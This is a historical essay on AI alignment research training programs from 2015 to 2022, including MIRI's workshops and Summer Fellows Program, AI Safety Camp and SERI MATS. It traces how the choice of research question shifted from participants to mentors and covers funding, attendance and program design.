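# From early alignment workshops to mentor-stream fellowships, 2015 to 2022

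## The programs, their organizers and the shortage they answered

Between 2015 and 2022, a few small organizations in California and Europe ran short programs to train people for AI alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. Over those years, the choice of research question passed from the trainees to the established researchers who supervised them. At the first AI Safety Camp (AISC), held on Gran Canaria in April 2018, participants listed the topics they wanted to work on and formed teams around the most popular ones, as Linda Linsefors, one of the organizers, reported that June. In 2022, applicants to the ML Alignment Theory Scholars program (SERI MATS) started instead from a list of researchers. The call for applications, *SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022* (2022), included questions from each mentor for applicants to answer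 in writing. The organizers added that, for the first few months, they would generally prefer scholars to work on a mentor's agenda rather than their own.

### A field without agreed problems

Developers train a modern AI system on data instead of writing out its rules, and they can't directly see what goals it has learned. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that provided a mentor for SERI MATS in 2022, says that such systems can show goal-directed behavior while people find it difficult to understand or control what the systems are "trying" to do. In its request for research proposals, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (2021) said it hoped for systems that try to do what their designers intended. "AI safety" is a looser and broader label. The first camp, for instance, also accepted topics in policy and strategy.

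Researchers agree on the aim far more than on how to reach it. A research agenda is a connected set of problems and a proposed way of attacking them, usually identified with one researcher or group. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published one at the start of 2015, and MIRI (2016) describes its three parts: making a system's reasoning highly reliable, making the system tolerant of its designers' errors, and specifying what it should value. One problem in the first part is logical uncertainty, or how to assign probabilities to mathematical claims that nobody has yet worked out. One requirement is that if a computation cannot output both 3 and 7, the probabilities of those two outputs should add up to at most 1, even before anyone runs it. Another is that a reasoner that has seen enough digits of π should come to expect 8s and 3s equally often, even without a proof that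 they are equally common. By early 2016 MIRI had one algorithm for each requirement, but the two seemed incompatible.

A newcomer has to follow a long argument to see why this bears on the safety of a powerful AI system, and many capable people have followed it and disagreed. MIRI itself changed the title of its agenda paper to make clear that it set out one specific approach and that others were possible.

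Alignment was pre-paradigmatic, meaning that its researchers did not yet agree on the central problems or methods. The term goes back to the philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn. The SERI MATS organizers used it in 2022 and concluded that they should support many agendas at once, so that one mistaken assumption would not undermine them all. The lack of agreement also made training awkward. A doctoral student in chemistry inherits problems that the whole department recognizes, but a trainee in alignment had to take a side on what the field was about just to pick a question. Established researchers knew the arguments better than trainees did, but could still be wrong about which ones mattered.

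### Organizers and funders

MIRI, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, did mostly mathematical research and ran the earliest of the programs. It ran the MIRI Summer Fellows Program (MSFP) with the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that teaches workshops on reasoning and decision-making. AISC grew out of a November 2017 conference in London, where Linsefors, a physicist by training, went to find research collaborators. Four other volunteers soon joined her as organizers. The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI), a group of faculty and students concerned with threats to humanity's survival, began SERI MATS in 2021 with a single mentor, Evan Hubinger of MIRI. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity that handles money and administration for university research groups, received the program's grants.

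Open Philanthropy and Effective Altruism Funds were recurring funders of these programs. Open Philanthropy recommended $195,000 for the first SERI MATS cohort and, according to its grant page *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative SERI MATS Program*, $1,008,127 for the second. Effective Altruism Funds, which pools donations and regrants them, had given AISC $180,000 by July 2022, according to the EA Forum's *AI Safety Camp* page. That page also lists $290,000 from the Future Fund, the philanthropic arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, and AISC did not pay out stipends it had committed to for its camp that autumn.

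The programs relied on a small circle of people and organizations. MIRI gave €3,223 toward the first camp, more than a quarter of its cost, and three years later SERI MATS had only one mentor, a MIRI researcher.

### Too few people to teach

MIRI began 2015 with three researchers and ended it with six. Only rough estimates exist for the size of the whole field at the end of the period. One of Chris Leong's interviewees in *Interviews on Improving the AI Safety Pipeline* reckoned that dropping the weakest 5 percent of alignment researchers would remove around ten people, which implies a field of about 200. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an essay from just after the period, repeats an estimate of 300 full-time technical safety researchers and compares it with the 30,000 people who attended a single machine learning conference in 2021. These are guesses about a field without clear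 boundaries, but even if they were off by a factor of two, the field would still be far smaller than that conference's attendance.

The small number of researchers mattered more because newcomers could not learn the subject from books alone. Hubinger told Leong that training was the hardest part of growing the field. He said a researcher needs a working model of AI and of AI safety, and the easiest way to get one is to copy it from somebody who has it. Reading is not enough, in his view, because the learner has to be able to probe the model. Learning therefore depended on conversation, which took time from people who were also supposed to be doing the research. In the SERI MATS trial, Hubinger gave each of 14 participants half an hour a week, or seven hours a week in total. He then halved the group and doubled each person's time, so the total stayed the same.

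Another of Leong's interviewees said that the field had few people who could both do research and manage researchers, as principal investigators do in university labs, and that this skill takes time to develop. JJ Hepburn, whose organization AI Safety Support advised newcomers, said that assessing applicants was expensive and slow, and thought reviewers worried more about accepting weak applicants than about rejecting good ones.

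Organizers described a shortage of available experts in 2018 and again in 2022, but built nearly opposite programs in response. In February 2018 Tom McGrath, Linsefors and their co-organizers wrote in *AI Safety Research Camp*, the proposal for the first camp, that few experts were available to train or organize newcomers. They therefore planned for participants to supply the ideas and for experts to act only as advisers, commenting on plans and drafts without supervising the work. Each adviser would spend one or two sessions of several hours on the proposed projects and about as long on the draft papers. In 2022 the SERI MATS organizers called mentor time their limiting constraint. They preferred to spend it on a few carefully filtered people, and hoped that scholars working as research assistants would save the mentors some time in return. The choice between these designs depends on whether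 an expert's time does more good in correcting other people's questions or in teaching people to work on the expert's own.

### The programs, 2015 to 2022

Two programs in the table below focus on teaching rather than a research project. The Human-aligned AI Summer School, first held in Prague in 2018, offers talks by researchers; *Apply now to Human-Aligned AI Summer School 2026* (2026) announced its sixth edition. AGI Safety Fundamentals is an online reading course on the risks of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher, wrote the curriculum, and an effective altruism group in Cambridge, England, ran the discussion groups. SERI recruited the first MATS participants from the course. By 2022 the organizers looked for applicants who already understood the field as well as graduates of the course did,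 so mentors no longer had to teach the basics.

The camp figures come from AI Safety Camp's own tally of its editions. The SERI MATS figures come from Leong's interview with Hubinger and two of the program's web pages, *Summer 2022* and *Winter 2023*. The MSFP figures come from MIRI's review of 2015, CFAR's *MIRI Summer Fellows Program 2019* (2019) and two announcements, *MIRI Summer Fellows Program applications open* (2019) and *AI Summer Fellows Program*. The AI Safety Research Program's *AISRP 2019* describes a longer European program related to the camps.

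| Dates | Program | Length and place | Participants | Who chose the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2015 | MIRI workshops | Six workshops | – | MIRI set the problem area; attendees brought ideas |
| 2015 to 2019, yearly | MSFP | Three weeks in 2015; about two weeks in 2019, at Bodega Bay, California | 20 to 24 in the edition named AI Summer Fellows Program | Participants and MIRI staff, among open questions |
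| April 2018 | AISC1 | Ten days, Gran Canaria | 20 | Participants |
| August 2018 | Human-aligned AI Summer School | About 15 hours of talks, Prague | – | No research project |
| October 2018 | AISC2 | Ten days, near Prague | 27 | Participants |
| April to May 2019 | AISC3 | Ten days, Madrid | 28 | Participants |
| October 2019 to March 2020 | AI Safety Research Program | Five days near Oxford, ten weeks remote, eight days near Prague | 20 | Participants, with comments from ten senior researchers |
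| **March 2020** | **Pandemic stops in-person events** | | | |
| May 2020 | AISC4 | Ten days, online instead of in Toronto | 24 | Participants |
| January to May 2021 | AISC5 | Four months, online | 22 | Participants |
| From January 2021 | AGI Safety Fundamentals | Seven weekly discussions, online | 168 in summer 2021 | Set readings; optional project of the participant's own |
| Late 2021 to early 2022 | SERI MATS, trial and first cohort | Six weeks part-time, then two months of research | 14, then about half | Mentor |
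| January to June 2022 | AISC6 | Almost five months, online | 45 | Mentors |
| Summer 2022 | SERI MATS | Five weeks online, eight in Berkeley | 31, with 7 mentors | Mentors' agendas |
| Winter 2022–23 | SERI MATS | Six weeks online, two months in Berkeley | 58, with 17 mentors | Mentors' agendas |

The table leaves out an invitation-only camp that brought 11 researchers together near Prague in October 2022.

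The last column changes abruptly in two separate organizations between the end of AISC5 in May 2021 and the start of AISC6 in January 2022. The programs' length and pay also changed around that time. The early camps were ten-day retreats that were free to attend but unpaid, while SERI MATS in 2022 lasted three months and offered each scholar a total of $22,000 for finishing, plus housing and office space. Comparing AISC1 with SERI MATS therefore also means comparing a short, unpaid program with a long, paid one. AISC5 and AISC6 are more alike, since both ran online over several months, but applications rose from 39 to 229, so the organizers of AISC6 had many more people to choose from.

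### Who recorded what happened

Most of the evidence about these programs comes from the people who ran them. Their announcements give dates, aims and selection rules, but were written to attract applicants and describe plans rather than outcomes. Retrospective accounts such as Linsefors's are franker about what went wrong, though the figures vary between accounts. She counted 32 applicants and 21 participants at the first camp, while the later tally has 31 and 20. The organizers also collected feedback forms, which all 20 participants filled in after AISC1 but only 19 of 45 did after AISC6. One question on AI Safety Camp's form asked how participants would describe the camp to a friend they thought should come, which invites praise.

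Outsiders did some of the interviewing. Leong talked to researchers, organizers and people trying to enter the field, and says they were not a random sample. Charlie Steiner based *Thoughts on AI Safety Camp* partly on conversations with camp participants, but the organizers did not talk to him. The career counts, again, come from the programs themselves. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* uses 72 replies, from 46 percent of the alumni of the first four cohorts, and the AISC organizers compiled the figures in *Funding case AI Safety Camp* while asking for money. Participants, by contrast, wrote their papers and forum posts about alignment and had no need to make a case for the program. Many of these papers and posts include dates, names and acknowledgments, from which a reader can sometimes work out whose idea a project was.

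## MIRI's workshops and Summer Fellows Program, 2015 to 2019

MIRI's events were only partly like the first AI Safety Camps. Attendees at both largely picked their own questions, but the schedules and application forms show that MIRI taught its own view of the problem first, had its researchers work alongside the attendees, and was looking for people to hire.

### Workshops and local groups in 2015

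MIRI had run research workshops since November 2012, and many of the same mathematicians and programmers kept coming back. In 2015 it added six three-day introductory workshops for newcomers, all in Berkeley. Three covered decision theory, the study of what makes a choice rational, two covered logical uncertainty, and one covered Vingean reflection, the problem of how a system can trust a successor whose reasoning it can't follow in detail. According to MIRI's *Research Workshops*, a list of topics and attendees, nine to eleven people came to each. The same four people from MIRI attended all six, and the other 40 attendees came once each, from places including Google, Yale, the Perimeter Institute and the Israel Defense Forces.

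The list has no timetables, but MIRI says that at all six workshops the group discussed open problems in one topic from its agenda and then began projects and collaborations on it. One such problem is how a program that will in fact output 3 should reason about what would happen if it output 7. The code determines the output, so the supposition contradicts mathematics, and in ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction. But an agent still needs a sensible answer to compare its options. At the first workshop Scott Garrabrant, then a visitor from UCLA, proposed a conjecture that tied such questions to the lengths of proofs. Another visitor, Sam Eisenstat, later showed that both the original conjecture and a revised version were false.

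Through a program called MIRIx, MIRI also reimbursed mathematicians, computer scientists and philosophers for workshops they organized themselves. MIRI counted 36 of these in 2015. Organizers chose the format, which could be a few friends reading MIRI papers, working at a whiteboard and going out to dinner, or several days of work on a single problem. MIRI sometimes sent a researcher to give a tutorial. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in Oxford hosted one MIRIx workshop where the attendees, including the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord, commented on MIRI's technical agenda.

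MIRI said it funded the scheme to get more people thinking about AI safety problems, to find researchers to invite to its main workshops, and to find researchers to hire. The events were therefore partly a way to select researchers in stages. Eisenstat and Garrabrant were newcomers in May 2015, and in August 2016 both attended a workshop that MIRI described as made up entirely of veterans.

### The Summer Fellows Program

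CFAR ran the first MSFP for MIRI from July 7 to 26, 2015, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*. The organizers called it a last-minute idea. They considered waiting a year because many people would already have summer plans, and they made the program conditional on finding at least 14 good participants. They went ahead partly because AI risk had become a more respectable subject over the previous year, and mathematicians who would have been hard to interest before were now applying.

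The second edition was smaller. MIRI's *Announcing a new colloquium series and fellows program* (2016) offered a "crash course" on the organization's active research projects and a retreat for staff and potential collaborators to get to know each other. Fourteen people came, ranging from undergraduates to startup founders and assistant professors. MIRI's *2016 summer program recap* (2016) describes four phases of the program.

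The program began with a four-day CFAR retreat, so participants spent most of their first week on how to think rather than on AI. After a day of rest, they had two days of teaching on MIRI's research agenda. They then worked with researchers on research topics for three days, much as they would have at a MIRI workshop, and took another day off.

In the last three days, participants practiced forecasting in the style of the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who studied how accurately people assign probabilities to future events. They also met MIRI researchers one-on-one, planned future research and collaborations, and discussed "security mindset", the habit of looking for ways a system could fail instead of reasons to expect it to work. The phases and rest days add up to 14 of the program's 16 days, so arrivals and departures presumably took up the other two. Joint research took up three of the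 twelve working days, one fewer than the CFAR retreat did.

MIRI tried a much looser format that summer with more experienced people. Over 22 days, more than 50 researchers from 25 institutions dropped in and out of a colloquium series at its office, which included 17 talks and four weekend workshops. Attendees liked it but said it needed more structure. MIRI concluded it should compress the schedule next time and return to focused events like its earlier workshops.

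The 2018 program ran for 18 days under the name AI Summer Fellows Program. The announcement, *AI Summer Fellows Program applications open* (2018), lists four skills: CFAR's rationality techniques, clear reasoning about the foundations of AI, technical forecasting, and alignment research. For alignment research, the organizers promised crash courses in reflection, logical uncertainty and decision theory, the same three topics as the 2015 workshops. Participants also tested a set of exercises on fixed-point theorems, which state when a function must map some point to itself. The MIRI researcher who wrote the exercises considered these theorems central to how he thought about agents.

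By 2019 the organizers had rewritten the list of skills. CFAR described the first as "doing rationality inside a human brain", meaning knowing how one's own thinking goes wrong and allowing for it. The second was epistemic rationality, especially noticing gaps in an argument and asking why anyone believes its conclusion. MIRI calls this kind of work "deconfusion". The third was knowledge of the field's open questions and the main disagreements among its leading researchers, including why a question can seem urgent under one set of assumptions and pointless under another.

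The fourth, "generative research skill", is the most relevant to who chooses the question. CFAR defined it as the ability to make real progress on alignment questions while keeping track of one's own thinking. It included improving one's mental tools and sharing the results in talks, papers and models. The aim was to become a thinker who can "locate a good question, sniff out promising threads" and work well with other researchers. The program thus set out to teach, among other things, how to find a question. Trainees who receive one from a supervisor can learn a great deal, but they get little practice at finding their own.

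MIRI's *MSFP 2019 participant application* fits that aim. MIRI asked applicants to describe a time they were wrong and to pick a technical claim they disagreed with. It suggested nine researchers who might have made such a claim, most of them from outside MIRI. It did not ask for a project proposal. MIRI said that much of the program's value came from "constructive intellectual disagreement".

Two puzzles tested reasoning more directly. In one, a bag holds two smaller bags, one with two red marbles and the other with one red and three blue. The applicant picks a small bag at random, draws a red marble and has to give the chance that the next marble from the same bag is also red. A red first draw is four times as likely from the all-red bag, so the answer is 4/5. The other puzzle is set in an infinite universe, where infinitely many people see a coin land heads, infinitely many see tails and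 infinitely many see it land on its side. The applicant has to say whether each outcome therefore has a one in three chance.

MIRI also asked applicants to explain "embedded agency" to a bright middle schooler. The term refers to the difficulties an agent faces when it is part of the world it reasons about, unlike a chess program, which is outside its board. MIRI used the term for much of its mathematical research, so applicants had to know what MIRI was working on, though they could disagree with it.

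### The writing days

On July 10, 2018, near the end of that year's program, the attendees spent the day writing posts for the AI Alignment Forum, a website where researchers publish and discuss alignment ideas. They wrote about ideas they had already been thinking about. *AI Alignment Writing Day 2018* (Pace, 2019) collects the 28 resulting posts. At the time, LessWrong, the larger discussion site connected to the forum, usually received five or six posts a day.

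The organizers meant the day as practice in using an online forum for research, where a writer publishes an idea early and learns from the comments whether it is worth pursuing. A day is long enough to find out whether someone has an idea they can explain, though not to produce a finished result. Linsefors, who had helped run the first AI Safety Camp three months earlier, wrote at least two of the posts, both on probability. Later that month, she and Hubinger, the future SERI MATS mentor, attended the last workshop on MIRI's list, a weekend for research interns, so people who built the later programs had first-hand experience of MIRI's format.

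MIRI and CFAR repeated the exercise on August 22, 2019. *AI Alignment Writing Day 2019* lists 32 posts, excluding the announcement. MIRI credited at least four of them to its own staff and interns, so not all were by trainees. Because so many posts arrived at once, the forum's organizers promised to feature a few at a time over the following weeks to give each another chance to receive comments.

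### What attendees chose and what MIRI chose

The writing days are the best evidence that attendees had a real choice, because nobody assigned the topics. The 2019 titles include an analysis of the board game Secret Hitler and a question about why human intelligence varies so much. Others are about ethics or how quickly AI might overtake people. But nearly half are about agents, decision theory or reasoning under logical uncertainty, which were MIRI's subjects.

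That proportion has at least two possible explanations. Two weeks of MIRI's teaching may have steered people toward its problems, or the people who applied and were accepted may already have been interested in them. The organizers said they were looking for people interested in parts of embedded agency. The titles alone don't show how much each explanation contributed. Either way, MIRI had a good deal of influence over who attended and what they learned before they made their choices.

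"Driven by participants' ideas" therefore fits the writing days and parts of the research sessions, but is too strong for the programs as a whole. In the 2015 workshops, MIRI chose the topic and the visitors looked for ways to approach it. In the 2016 program, participants took a course on the agenda before they did any research. Unlike SERI MATS later, MIRI did not assign each trainee to one researcher to advance that researcher's project. Trainees at MIRI's events could decide that a problem was badly posed and drop it.

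The freedom that made MSFP good training also made it a good way for MIRI to assess future staff. In its fundraising appeal, MIRI (2019) wrote that individual views and "research taste" tended to set the direction of its more mathematical work, and that it didn't expect its researchers to share one view of the problem. MIRI therefore needed people who could find their own questions, and watching them try for two weeks was probably a better test than an interview.

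Hiring became a more explicit purpose of the programs over time. In 2016 MIRI said that the fellows program had helped it identify researchers to hire but focused mainly on teaching skills and introducing people to MIRI's research. At the end of 2017 it announced that it wanted about ten new research staff within two years. A year later MIRI (2018) described its new programs as a way to recruit research staff and enlarge the pool of alignment researchers. Some of the grants that funded MIRI's own research also funded the programs. Open Philanthropy (2019) recommended $2,652,500 for MIRI over two years, for planned activities that included alignment research, the summer fellows program and workshops for computer scientists.

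### AI Risk for Computer Scientists

Those workshops were the AI Risk for Computer Scientists series (AIRCS), which MIRI and CFAR began in February 2018. Each lasted four to five days and brought about 15 participants to the former bed-and-breakfast in Bodega Bay that also housed MSFP in 2019. Attendance was free, including flights from anywhere in the world. While MSFP was mainly for mathematicians, AIRCS was for programmers and computer scientists. The organizers recruited heavily among functional programmers, who build software out of functions in the mathematical sense. MIRI was writing much of its own code in Haskell, a functional language.

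MIRI's *AI Risk for Computer Scientists* describes a typical day at AIRCS as talks, classes, discussions and walks in the morning and afternoon, with games or a night hike in the evening. The material combined rationality techniques with forecasting, different researchers' views of where the technical problems lie, and possible paths for research. Participants heard about several approaches to alignment, but there was no research phase in which they could spend several days trying one.

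In *AIRCS workshop how I failed to be recruited at MIRI*, a participant named Arthur describes classes of an hour and ten minutes, separated by twenty-minute breaks. The staff taught each class to between a quarter and half of the participants at a time, repeated it until everyone had taken it, and changed the groups often. Participants practiced CFAR's techniques on either an AI problem or a personal one. Arthur, whose background was in logic and the theory of computation, chose personal problems because he had no idea how to start on the AI ones. Anyone could offer a topic for the breakout sessions, and one person lectured on category theory and quantum circuits.

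Arthur was also applying for an internship at MIRI. He had done two interviews and a paid two-day programming task, and the recruiter, Buck Shlegeris, wanted to see him at the workshop before deciding. Arthur found it awkward to be open about his feelings in group exercises in front of people who might hire him. MIRI turned him down a few days after the workshop. Shlegeris replied publicly that the workshop had made the difference, because it confirmed his guess that Arthur didn't yet know enough about AI safety. He disputed parts of Arthur's account, including the description of the exercises, but agreed that combining a workshop with a job interview was awkward. Someone on CFAR's side replied that recruiting for MIRI was only part of the purpose, and that the organizers hoped participants would pursue various careers in AI safety. One unsuccessful applicant's experience may not be typical,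 but he and Shlegeris agreed that attending the workshop had been part of his assessment.

By the end of 2019, AIRCS had become MIRI's main way of finding people. MIRI reported that it typically drew its hires and candidates for job trials from the series, and that MSFP played a similar role for mathematicians. MIRI ran eight AIRCS workshops that year and planned ten for 2020. At about 15 people each, the eight workshops would have reached about 120 people, several times as many as one summer program. Most people who attended MIRI's events in 2019 therefore never reached the stage of choosing a research question there.

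### How the programs ended

The last AIRCS workshops took place in late 2019 and early 2020, before the pandemic. In March 2020 MIRI moved much of its work out of Berkeley to more rural places, and the workshops went on hold. MIRI later wrote that, as of 2023, it wasn't actively planning more workshops.

The pandemic explains why the workshops stopped better than it explains why they never resumed. At the end of 2020, MIRI (2020) reported that the research it had started in 2017 had "largely failed". That research sought new foundations for AI that people could align, without relying on the machine learning methods behind most current systems. MIRI's leaders no longer had enough hope in the work to make it their main effort, some of its staff were leaving, and the organization was looking for a new strategy. MIRI had been paying the direct costs of AIRCS and lending it researchers in order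 to hire programmers for such projects, so it had much less reason to do so once they ended. People at CFAR saw this as the main reason the workshops did not return after vaccines arrived.

The end of MSFP is harder to explain. In December 2019 MIRI was considering a shorter version for the following summer, but the 2019 program was the last, and MIRI seems never to have said why. The pandemic would have been reason enough to cancel a residential retreat in 2020. The failure of the 2017 projects is a weaker explanation here than for AIRCS, because MSFP recruited mathematicians for a line of research that MIRI continued. The public work MIRI found most interesting in 2020 was two new mathematical frameworks for reasoning about agents, one by Garrabrant and one by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel. But MIRI was unsure what to work on next, so it was in a poor position to teach newcomers its agenda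 or promise them jobs. MIRIx, which required much less work from MIRI's staff, lasted longer, but MIRI had discontinued it by 2024.

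## The first AI Safety Camps: participants propose the projects

MIRI ran its programs partly to find staff. Most of AI Safety Camp's founders, by contrast, were looking for a way into alignment research themselves and had no research agenda to teach.

Linsefors had been studying AI safety online when she went to the London conference in November 2017. She hoped to find what she called a "multiplayer solution", a way to find research partners that would also help others in her position. She came out of conversations in the corridors with a vague plan to rent a venue somewhere and invite people to try doing research together. Tom McGrath, a mathematics doctoral student at Imperial College London, overheard her describing the plan and wanted to pursue it. While couchsurfing, Linsefors met Remmelt Ellen, who ran operations for an effective altruism group in the Netherlands, and she and Ellen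 set up a Facebook group and a form for anyone interested. Nandi Schoots and David Kristoffersson found the group and joined the first call. Linsefors later reported that the core team came together within a week.

### The February 2018 proposal

*AI Safety Research Camp* made the organizers' vague plan specific. Experts would help about 20 participants refine their ideas into projects that were tractable, suited the format and addressed an unanswered question. Participants would then form teams of three to five and work online for a few months, spending five to ten hours a week on the project and meeting weekly. In July or August, they would all meet for two weeks to write first drafts of papers.

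The organizers illustrated this with an imaginary team. Several applicants mention an interest in interruptibility, the problem of building a system that people can safely interrupt. They read each other's proposals and decide to test a range of approaches in a gridworld, a tiny game-like environment for testing whether an agent behaves safely. Advisers read the plan, pick out the most promising parts and explain why some approaches can't work. When the team later needs a new gridworld, its adviser puts it in touch with an engineer at DeepMind. The team drafts a paper at the camp, revises it after more comments, and gets it into a conference workshop.

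In this account, the experts had most of their influence before the work started, when they cut down the plan. The organizers wanted this. They expected advisers to share unpublished information and a sense of what people in the field found interesting. This would keep the projects in line with current priorities, but it also meant that not every participant's proposal would go ahead.

The organizers kept the experts' role small partly because they wanted participants to become as independent as possible. They also had little choice, since their informal inquiries suggested that experts would help at the beginning and end but would be harder to recruit for ongoing help.

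The organizers named a poor choice of question as one of the main ways the camp could fail. A project had to produce something within a few months, so it couldn't be open-ended or conceptually complex, and it had to split into parts that several people could work on at once. Most projects would also stay close to existing work, for instance by starting from the "further work" section of a recent paper. The organizers acknowledged that these constraints favored incremental research over completely new approaches.

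The organizers didn't think the drawback was very serious, because published safety papers list plenty of useful open questions. They do, but researchers in a field without agreed problems have less reason than most to rely on existing papers when choosing what to work on next. The organizers also said the camp was partly meant to produce researchers who could take on riskier work later. Testing that claim requires looking at what team members did in the following years rather than at what the teams wrote at the camp.

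The length of the program and the size of the teams pushed projects toward incremental work more than the participants' role in proposing them did. An expert designing a project for four beginners to complete in the same few months would probably also choose something small and close to a published paper. Incremental results from a camp team are therefore weak evidence against letting trainees choose their own projects.

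### Ten days on Gran Canaria

The organizers planned to test the format on Gran Canaria in April, with a dozen people in a rented apartment, before running the full camp in the summer. But 32 people had applied by February, and most of the applications were good, so they booked an entire hostel and held the full camp in April instead, which left them three fewer months to plan. Linsefors wrote that the organizers rushed out documents and spent too little time comparing venues, and that these mistakes were expensive.

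The organizers invited every applicant to an interview and accepted 25, of whom 21 could come. They then arranged a series of calls to form teams around the topics people preferred. Applications closed on February 12 and the camp opened on April 12. The teams had roughly six weeks of that time to prepare, which left about two and a half weeks to interview everyone, settle the topics and form the teams.

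Five teams formed this way, and each decided how to use its six weeks. Some divided up the reading so that nobody would have to study papers on the island. Others wrote research proposals and sent them to senior researchers, including Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong and Owain Evans of FHI. The organizers had intended experts to refine the questions before the teams formed, but experts saw a plan only after a team had settled on its topic, if they saw one at all.

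At the camp, the teams spent the second and third days on research, presented their ideas on the fourth, and then had half a day off. The fifth and sixth days mixed research with sessions meant to get teams unstuck. In one exercise, pairs of participants explained their research problems aloud to each other. In another, called a Hamming circle, small groups of people from different teams discussed each person's most important problem. Everyone had the seventh day off. The teams then worked for three more days, gave final presentations on the evening of the tenth, and filled in feedback forms before leaving the next morning.

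Seven of the eleven days included team research, whereas MIRI's 2016 summer program had set aside three days for it. There were no teachers, and the organizers expected each team's members to have the necessary knowledge between them. Participants used a blackboard in the dining room to advertise their own activities, from morning yoga to a talk on AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. Two people who had mentored at CFAR workshops were there to help with personal problems and disputes, but they had only a handful of conversations. A few participants found the sessions for getting unstuck surprisingly useful. Linsefors still recommended making them optional and moving them to the evening, because they took daylight hours away from research.

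The camp cost €11,572, or about €550 per participant, not counting some items the organizers paid for themselves. The largest donation, €4,000, came from Lotta and Claes Linsefors. Greg Colbourn, who was setting up a hotel in Blackpool, England, with free rooms for researchers, gave €3,430, and the Centre for Effective Altruism gave €2,961. The organizers sent the unspent money to the Czech group that was preparing the next camp.

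The proposal called for the main camp to produce at least three promising draft papers within six months, and for at least three participants to have funding or a research job within a year. Linsefors reported that the camp met the funding and jobs target in less than a month, after Paul Christiano, an established alignment researcher, funded the team working on bounded rationality. This target was an easy test of the format, since many of the participants were already junior researchers or had decided to become researchers.

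### Topics, teams and advisers

Linsefors identified two parts of the format that needed work, one of which was team formation. The organizers accepted applicants on the condition that they find a team, so people who had passed the interview still didn't know whether they would be going.

The difficulty was whether to settle the participants, the topics or the teams first. Organizers who accept people before choosing topics may end up with someone who suits none of the topics. If they fix the topics first, they have to guess what their applicants can do. They could also form the teams first and let each one choose a topic, but then the members may have little in common. At AISC1 the organizers tried to settle all three at once. Linsefors thought this had worked acceptably but could be smoother and easier to follow. One group of five, working on irrationality, split in two because one of its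 topics was too small for five people. She recommended no more than four to a team.

The organizers also had trouble finding advisers. Many senior researchers answered emails slowly, presumably because they were busy. If the organizers waited until the teams had chosen their topics, the advisers might not answer in time to help, but if they wrote earlier, many of the people they contacted would turn out not to specialize in any of the final topics. The organizers had no time to work out a strategy, so the teams ended up approaching the advisers the organizers had managed to find.

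Linsefors hoped that starting earlier would solve this, and more time would have helped with the slow replies. But even with an early start, organizers can't know which experts they will need if participants choose the topics after they arrive. Programs in which an expert sets the question avoid this problem because the organizers recruit the expert first.

### Prague and Madrid

Most of the original organizers were exhausted after Gran Canaria and didn't want to lead another camp soon. Some participants took over and ran AISC2 near Prague with the Czech Association for Effective Altruism. The announcement, *What is the AI Safety Camp?*, described the same format, with seven weeks of online preparation in groups of three to five, followed by ten days together. Each team was to produce a paper, a long blog post or a code repository. The suggested areas ranged from decision theory to policy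 and included several problems then prominent in machine learning safety, such as how to stop an agent from causing side effects that its designers hadn't thought to forbid.

In the comments under the announcement, a critic of the camp's funding proposed nearly the opposite design. Experts would submit projects, and each would employ junior researchers and guide them systematically, as a principal investigator does at a university. The critic wanted this done inside existing universities with public money. Defenders of the camp replied that public grants would take longer to get, and that the camp was there to help new researchers enter the field. They said less about guidance, which turned out to be the more important issue.

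Later camps also admitted more people with less experience, who had spent less time thinking about which problems to work on. They had more to gain from a camp than the AISC1 participants, who already knew the field fairly well, but they were less prepared for the first task, which was to propose ideas and gather around them. The average feedback rating for topic generation fell from 4.17 out of 5 at AISC1 to 3.19 at AISC2, and one respondent asked the organizers to avoid teams in which nobody had proposed the team's topic. The rating recovered to 3.92 at AISC3, so inexperience can't be the whole explanation.

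The table compares the five camps with the AI Safety Research Program. The camp figures come from the organizers' later tally, which for AISC1 differs slightly from Linsefors's.

| Program | Applied | Accepted | Took part | Teams | Cost per participant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISC1, 2018 | 31 | 27 | 20 | 5 | €579 |
| AISC2, 2018 | 57 | 37 | 27 | 10 | €547 |
| AISC3, 2019 | 69 | 40 | 28 | 9 | €750 |
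| AI Safety Research Program, 2019–20 | 44 | 20 | 20 | 6 | – |
| AISC4, 2020 | 36 | 32 | 24 | 6 | $465 |
| AISC5, 2021 | 39 | 23 | 22 | 6 | $463 |

The organizers list 12 teams for AISC5, but their summary of the camp's projects describes six. With 12 teams, each would have averaged fewer than two people, so six is more likely.

At each of the first four camps, between a fifth and a third of accepted applicants never took part. Losing one person is serious for a team of three or four, especially if that person proposed the topic. AISC2 averaged fewer than three people per team.

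AISC3, in Madrid, had the most applicants of the five camps and was the most expensive per head. Seven of the 40 people accepted were also organizers, and five of those seven had been participants at an earlier camp. *April 2019* (2019), a list of grants from the Long-Term Future Fund, one of the Effective Altruism Funds, includes $25,000 for the camps, granted to Johannes Heidecke, an organizer of AISC2 and AISC3.

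### The AI Safety Research Program

The organizers returned to the fund a few months later with plans for a fourth camp. In their application, quoted in the Long-Term Future Fund's *August 2019* (2019), they argued that people starting a research career had few options in Europe, since internships and MSFP had limited places and were mostly American. They added that mentoring individuals took more of an expert's time than guiding a team. They proposed to begin with three or four days for participants to come up with projects and form teams, followed by the online work and the retreat.

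Oliver Habryka, the fund manager who recommended the $41,000 grant, was less certain about it than about any of his other recommendations that round. He worried most that the camps gave participants too little feedback and mentorship. He thought feedback on a research direction was one of the most important things a newcomer could get. Every team at AISC2 had produced something, which he counted strongly in the camp's favor. But as far as he could see, no alignment researcher had commented on any of it, perhaps because much of the work was in code repositories and similar formats that take a long time to read.

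Habryka said he hadn't looked closely at the camps and had low expectations of most work of this kind. After approving the grant, he learned that some of the comments he had heard were actually about the Human-aligned AI Summer School, which shared organizers with the camp. His judgment of the work's quality therefore deserves little weight, but his point about feedback deserves more because the first camp's organizers had described the same weakness.

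By then the organizers had renamed the camp the AI Safety Research Program and arranged for experienced researchers to attend the opening workshop. Habryka said that these changes made him more optimistic and that the organizers had made them independently of his comments.

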